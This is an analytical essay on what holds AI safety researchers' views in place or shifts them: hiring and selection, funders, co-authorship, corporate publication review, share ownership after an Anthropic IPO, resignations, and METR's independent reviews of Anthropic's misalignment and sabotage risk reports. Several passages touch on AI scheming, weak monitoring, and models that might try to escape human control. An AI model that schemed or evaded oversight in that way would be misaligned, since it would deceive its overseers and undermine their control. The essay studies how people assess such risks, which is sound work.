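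Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research and has seen the same systems appear, yet he has hardly changed his views. He regards talk of AI wiping out humanity as unfounded, and thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, which he says will require learning from the physical world. In 2024 he was still saying that language models can't solve problems they haven't been trained on. That claim has proved wrong, since the olympiad problems that models solved in 2025 were new, and no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to learn from until it helped to find one in November 2026. A defender of the claim could reply that the models had trained on similar problems, but then it would be hard to name any result that would count against it. These results don't settle his broader claim about the physical world,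 because he would expect language models to do best in fields like mathematics.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, came to the question from outside AI. He first heard MIRI's case in 2007. In 2012 he published a long critique, arguing among other things that people would probably build AI as a tool that answers questions and has no goals of its own. By 2016 he had publicly reversed himself and made AI risk a priority. He later explained that he had considered MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements the most important fact about it, and his view shifted after prominent people, including some machine learning researchers, received Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* well.

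Ngo reads this as a failure to learn, because Karnofsky changed his mind about the problem but kept judging researchers by their prestige, a habit that had misled him for eight years. A kinder reading is that people who can't assess a technical argument have good reason to treat experts' reactions as evidence, and to change their minds when those reactions change.

Yudkowsky has changed his mind on some major questions, though he is usually cited as someone who never updates. In the 1990s he wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, but in the early 2000s he decided that it would be deadly by default. He has also said that GPT-4 was more capable than he expected that kind of system to become. For about two decades, however, he has held that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He argues that training selects for behaviour, and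 that developers can't see or choose the goals that produce it.

Yudkowsky may be right not to have changed his mind. If his view predicts well-behaved chatbots, rapid progress and occasional alarming incidents, then none of these should have changed it, and a critic would have to challenge his starting point. But he could use the same defence if he were wrong. In 2022 Christiano wrote that they had also searched for claims Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could stake something on a surprising prediction. They failed to find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

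## What in the make-up of the AI safety field holds positions in place or loosens them?

AI safety is too young for the deaths of researchers to have changed it much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000, and most of the field's organisations are less than ten years old, so few of their founders have retired, let alone died. If the replacement of researchers is changing opinion in the field, it must be mainly through hiring and resignation. Hiring changes who is in the field faster than deaths do, but it also lets existing researchers choose who joins them.

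### How soon newcomers will outnumber incumbents

A field that isn't growing, and whose members work for 40 years, takes about 20 years to replace half of them. AI safety should take far less. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts governance, policy and advocacy at about 500 full-time staff, growing by roughly 30% a year. Technical research had about 600 and was growing by 21%. If g is the yearly growth rate and d is the share of existing members who leave each year, newcomers make up half the field after:

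years = ln 2 / ln[(1 + g) / (1 − d)]

| Part of the field | Nobody leaves | One in ten leaves each year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research (21% growth) | 3.6 years | 2.3 years |
| Governance, policy and advocacy (30% growth) | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |

If growth continues at these rates, the people counted as doing technical safety research in September 2025 will be a minority by spring 2029, or by early 2028 if one in ten of them leaves each year.

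These headcounts are rough. The author searched for organisations that focus on AI safety and estimated their staff from their websites, which leaves out many academics, several Chinese groups and anyone who does similar work under another name. One Berkeley centre was listed with ten people, but a member thought it had about 18. These omissions affect the total more than the growth rate, unless the missing part of the field is growing at a different speed.

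Newcomers will also become the majority before they have most of the influence. Organisations have plenty of junior applicants but few senior people who can supervise them, so a small group of incumbents decides what many newcomers work on.

### Do newcomers bring new views?

Competition for places lets established researchers be very selective about newcomers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article based partly on interviews with researchers. The programme's admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

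Suppose 1,000 people apply to such a programme, and 200 of them share the incumbents' view on some disputed question. If the selectors admit 8% of those 200 and 2% of the other 800, they take 16 from each group, so half of the new class holds the view, compared with a fifth of the applicants. The selectors needn't intend this, because applicants who share their assumptions may write proposals that look better informed.

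If 80% of incumbents and 50% of newcomers hold the view, 65% of the field will hold it once newcomers make up half. If selectors ignored opinions, only 20% of newcomers would hold the view, and the figure for the field would be 50%. In this example, selection halves the change that newcomers bring, even without counting their mentors' influence on them.

MATS could test whether its training moves people towards their mentors' views. It could survey applicants before making its decisions and again a year later, then compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If the two groups started with similar views and those admitted moved towards their mentors', training would be the likely cause. Until someone collects such data, the idea that AI safety trains people into existing opinions is plausible but unproven.

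Interviews suggest that AI safety researchers disagree about some of the field's standard views. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024, reports more opposition to those views than the interviewer expected. Seven researchers accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly disagreed with it. When asked about the field's mistakes, several named its insularity and a lack of independent thought.

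The interviewer deliberately sought a range of opinions, which would make the field look more divided than it is. But everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI took part, which would make it look less divided. In the interviews, Daniel Filan recalled that people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about, and later came to expect a language model. If he is right, shared enthusiasm can lead many researchers, including established ones, to change their views at once, though not necessarily for good reasons.

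### Funders, friends and forums

Few of the life scientists in the study by Azoulay and colleagues sat on grant panels or edited journals, so they could rarely have kept rivals out directly. AI safety's largest funder has more power than any of them had. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI. Donors tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, also pay for training programmes such as MATS. US government agencies have funded little alignment research, so a nonprofit that loses these donors has few alternatives.

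Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this money steers research. He attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". He may be right, but funders could also have been responding to researchers' own enthusiasm. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work on the subject, so a major backer can still reduce its support for a well-funded topic. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticises the field's dependence on a few donors, so its grants evidently don't always prevent criticism.

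Many AI safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area also share offices, friends and sometimes homes with the people whose work they judge. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told the publication Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than checking a stranger. But a hirer who relies on acquaintances will mostly meet people who have heard the same arguments.

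Co-authorship shows a similar division on a larger scale. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned more with present harms such as bias. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

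If one field had four times as many authors as the other, random pairing would keep 68% of collaborations within a field, so the observed 80% is not far above what chance could produce. People who study different questions also have little reason to write together. It is more worrying that so many of the links between the fields come from a few papers, because much of the contact could end if a few people changed jobs. But co-authorship can't show whether researchers in one field read the other's evidence and reject it.

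In a paper that Transformer quotes, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues note that a small, overlapping group of researchers wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They add that these researchers already expected very powerful AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues fear a repeat of the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped that apes could learn language read too much into the apes' signs. Overlapping authorship makes shared errors more likely, but a critic would still have to find the errors in particular experiments.

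Much of the field's work appears on the forum LessWrong or as preprints, long before a journal could publish it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Fast publication should help people change their minds, since critics can reply within hours, though most of those who reply already read the forum. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

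The computer scientist David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common reason was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Submitting to a conference would put their work in front of anonymous reviewers they hadn't chosen, though those reviewers may be slow and careless.

Companies own the most capable AI models and decide what employees may publish about them, a barrier that most biologists don't face. A former OpenAI employee said that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers mainly for how they would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

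Suppose a company's researchers obtain ten reassuring results and ten worrying ones, and the company's reviewers clear nine of the reassuring results and five of the worrying ones for publication. Outsiders see 14 results, of which 64% are reassuring. They could update on each result by Bayes' rule and still end up too optimistic, unless they allow for the filter. The bias can also run the other way, because companies also publicise dangers to present themselves as the responsible ones to handle them. The testimony about OpenAI is evidence that commercial interests affect what researchers publish, but it doesn't show that those interests affect what researchers believe.

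### Salaries, shares and standing

The money at stake grew on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic went public at $83 a share. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). An employee with 20,000 shares would have held $1.66 million at the offer price. By December 4, after a fall and a recovery, the stock was about 45% above that price, according to Fortune, making those shares worth about $2.4 million.

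An employee who owns shares in an AI company loses no money by privately deciding that AI is more dangerous, because the share price doesn't depend on what one person believes. Saying so in public might get them fired or damage the company. Shares therefore give people a direct reason to keep quiet, but only an indirect reason to believe something comfortable. Shares can also make it easier to speak out, since an employee who has sold enough of them can afford to resign.

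Reviews of passive smoking were far more likely to find no harm when their authors had ties to the tobacco industry. In AI safety, it is so far only a suspicion that owning shares in an AI company affects researchers' beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a counterexample to the simplest version of this idea, in which anyone with shares plays down the risks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues, he wrote that current models were mostly well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. In September 2026 he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*.

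Anthropic has always said that AI is dangerous, but its business depends on the further belief that a careful company should build it anyway. The company's interests may therefore put more pressure on that belief than on belief in the danger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended building AI in an October 2026 reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier.

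Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's warnings, including deals for $500 billion in computing power and the removal of unilateral commitments to slow down. Amodei conceded some mistakes and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting a California safety law and placing strict biological safeguards on its models. These decisions are fair evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence for the theory, because a company could make all of them and still speed up a race that would have been safer without that company.

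Nonprofits also have financial stakes. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the evaluator's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses money that would give a donor editorial control. But if donations from Anthropic employees fell by half, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue. The flotation could increase this kind of dependence across the field, because it gives many people who care about AI safety much more money to donate.

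Organisations that warn about AI also need donors to keep believing the danger is serious. A nonprofit whose staff decided alignment was easy would struggle to justify its next grant. But researchers at these organisations may have chosen the work because they were already worried.

Reputation also discourages people on both sides from changing their positions. A person who resigns with a public warning gains an audience that may lose interest if the warning softens, and a professor known for dismissing the danger gets invited to repeat that view. LeCun and Yudkowsky would both have a lot to retract if they changed their minds. But each held his view before it brought him most of his present audience, so the audience can at most help explain why he has kept it, not why he adopted it.

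### Leaving and staying

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On October 8, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too.

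People who give up a good job to issue a warning probably believe it, but, like the field's famous converts, they are a poor guide to how their colleagues' opinions are changing. Coxon and Hubinger both regarded extinction as a real possibility while working at Anthropic, but one left and the other stayed. They seem to have disagreed more about the company, or about where they could do the most good, than about the danger.

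Departures can also widen the gap between organisations' average views without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a company's safety team has 100 people who put the risk of catastrophe at 30% on average, and a nonprofit has 50 people who put it at 40%. If ten of the company's most worried researchers, who average 70%, move to the nonprofit, the company's average falls to about 26% and the nonprofit's rises to 45%.

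| | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Company (100 people, then 90) | 30% | 25.6% |
| Nonprofit (50 people, then 60) | 40% | 45% |
| Both together | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The gap grows from 10 points to more than 19, although none of the 150 people has changed their mind. If staff in each place mostly talk to one another, the remaining employees will now hear from fewer worried colleagues and the nonprofit's staff will hear from more. That could then shift the two groups' opinions in opposite directions.

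One argument for worried employees to stay at an AI company is that they can object before a decision is made and see evidence that outsiders don't. If they leave, the company may replace them with people who find its plans easier to accept. But this argument applies equally well however badly the company behaves, so someone can use it to put off leaving indefinitely. Employees could guard against this by writing down, while they are still undecided, what the company would have to do for them to resign. Besides making a protest, those who leave can speak more freely, and their departure may make it harder for the company to recruit.

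### Outside assessors

Companies have begun to offer a third option, giving outsiders inside access without hiring them. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. It said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Under the terms, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

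Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which still fell under older, weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted anything they wrote. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

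The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said, but more because of the models' limited capabilities than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would infer.

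METR had accepted similar conclusions before. Its agreement in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also depended partly on models' limited capabilities. In May 2026 METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a model automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this and relied partly on its own tests. Reassurance based on limited capabilities stops being valid as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" by August.

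Such a verdict is reassuring only to the extent that METR would have reached a different one if the risk were high. Suppose an assessor would agree with Anthropic 90% of the time if the risk is low and 30% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and a reader who was 70% confident that the risk is low should move to about 88%. If ties to the company or poor methods raise those figures to 95% and 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the reader should move only to about 73%.

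Critics think METR is closer to the second case. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has about 35 employees and shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

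The rules on conflicts of interest also have gaps. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, includes the question of whether any assessor currently works for the company under review. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, one person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No". The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The forum's standard also doesn't expressly bar a rival of the company under review from controlling an assessor. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls it.

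These ties are good reasons for suspicion, but none of them shows that METR changed a finding, and its November work is some evidence that it didn't. Two weeks before the flotation, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted with Amodei's calls to slow down. The same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor that wanted only to please the company would probably have left that out.

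Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Better rules wouldn't solve this problem, since even an entirely independent assessor would often approve a dangerous model if its tests were unreliable. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that many people can work on better methods. In the November assessment, though, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

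Readers therefore have to take METR's interpretation partly on trust. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other people have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. Such distrust matters for the FRI debate because its best crux for narrowing the gap depends on a verdict from METR or a similar group. A sceptic would discount an alarming verdict if they saw METR as part of the worried camp. Worried researchers who see it as dependent on the companies would likewise discount a reassuring one.
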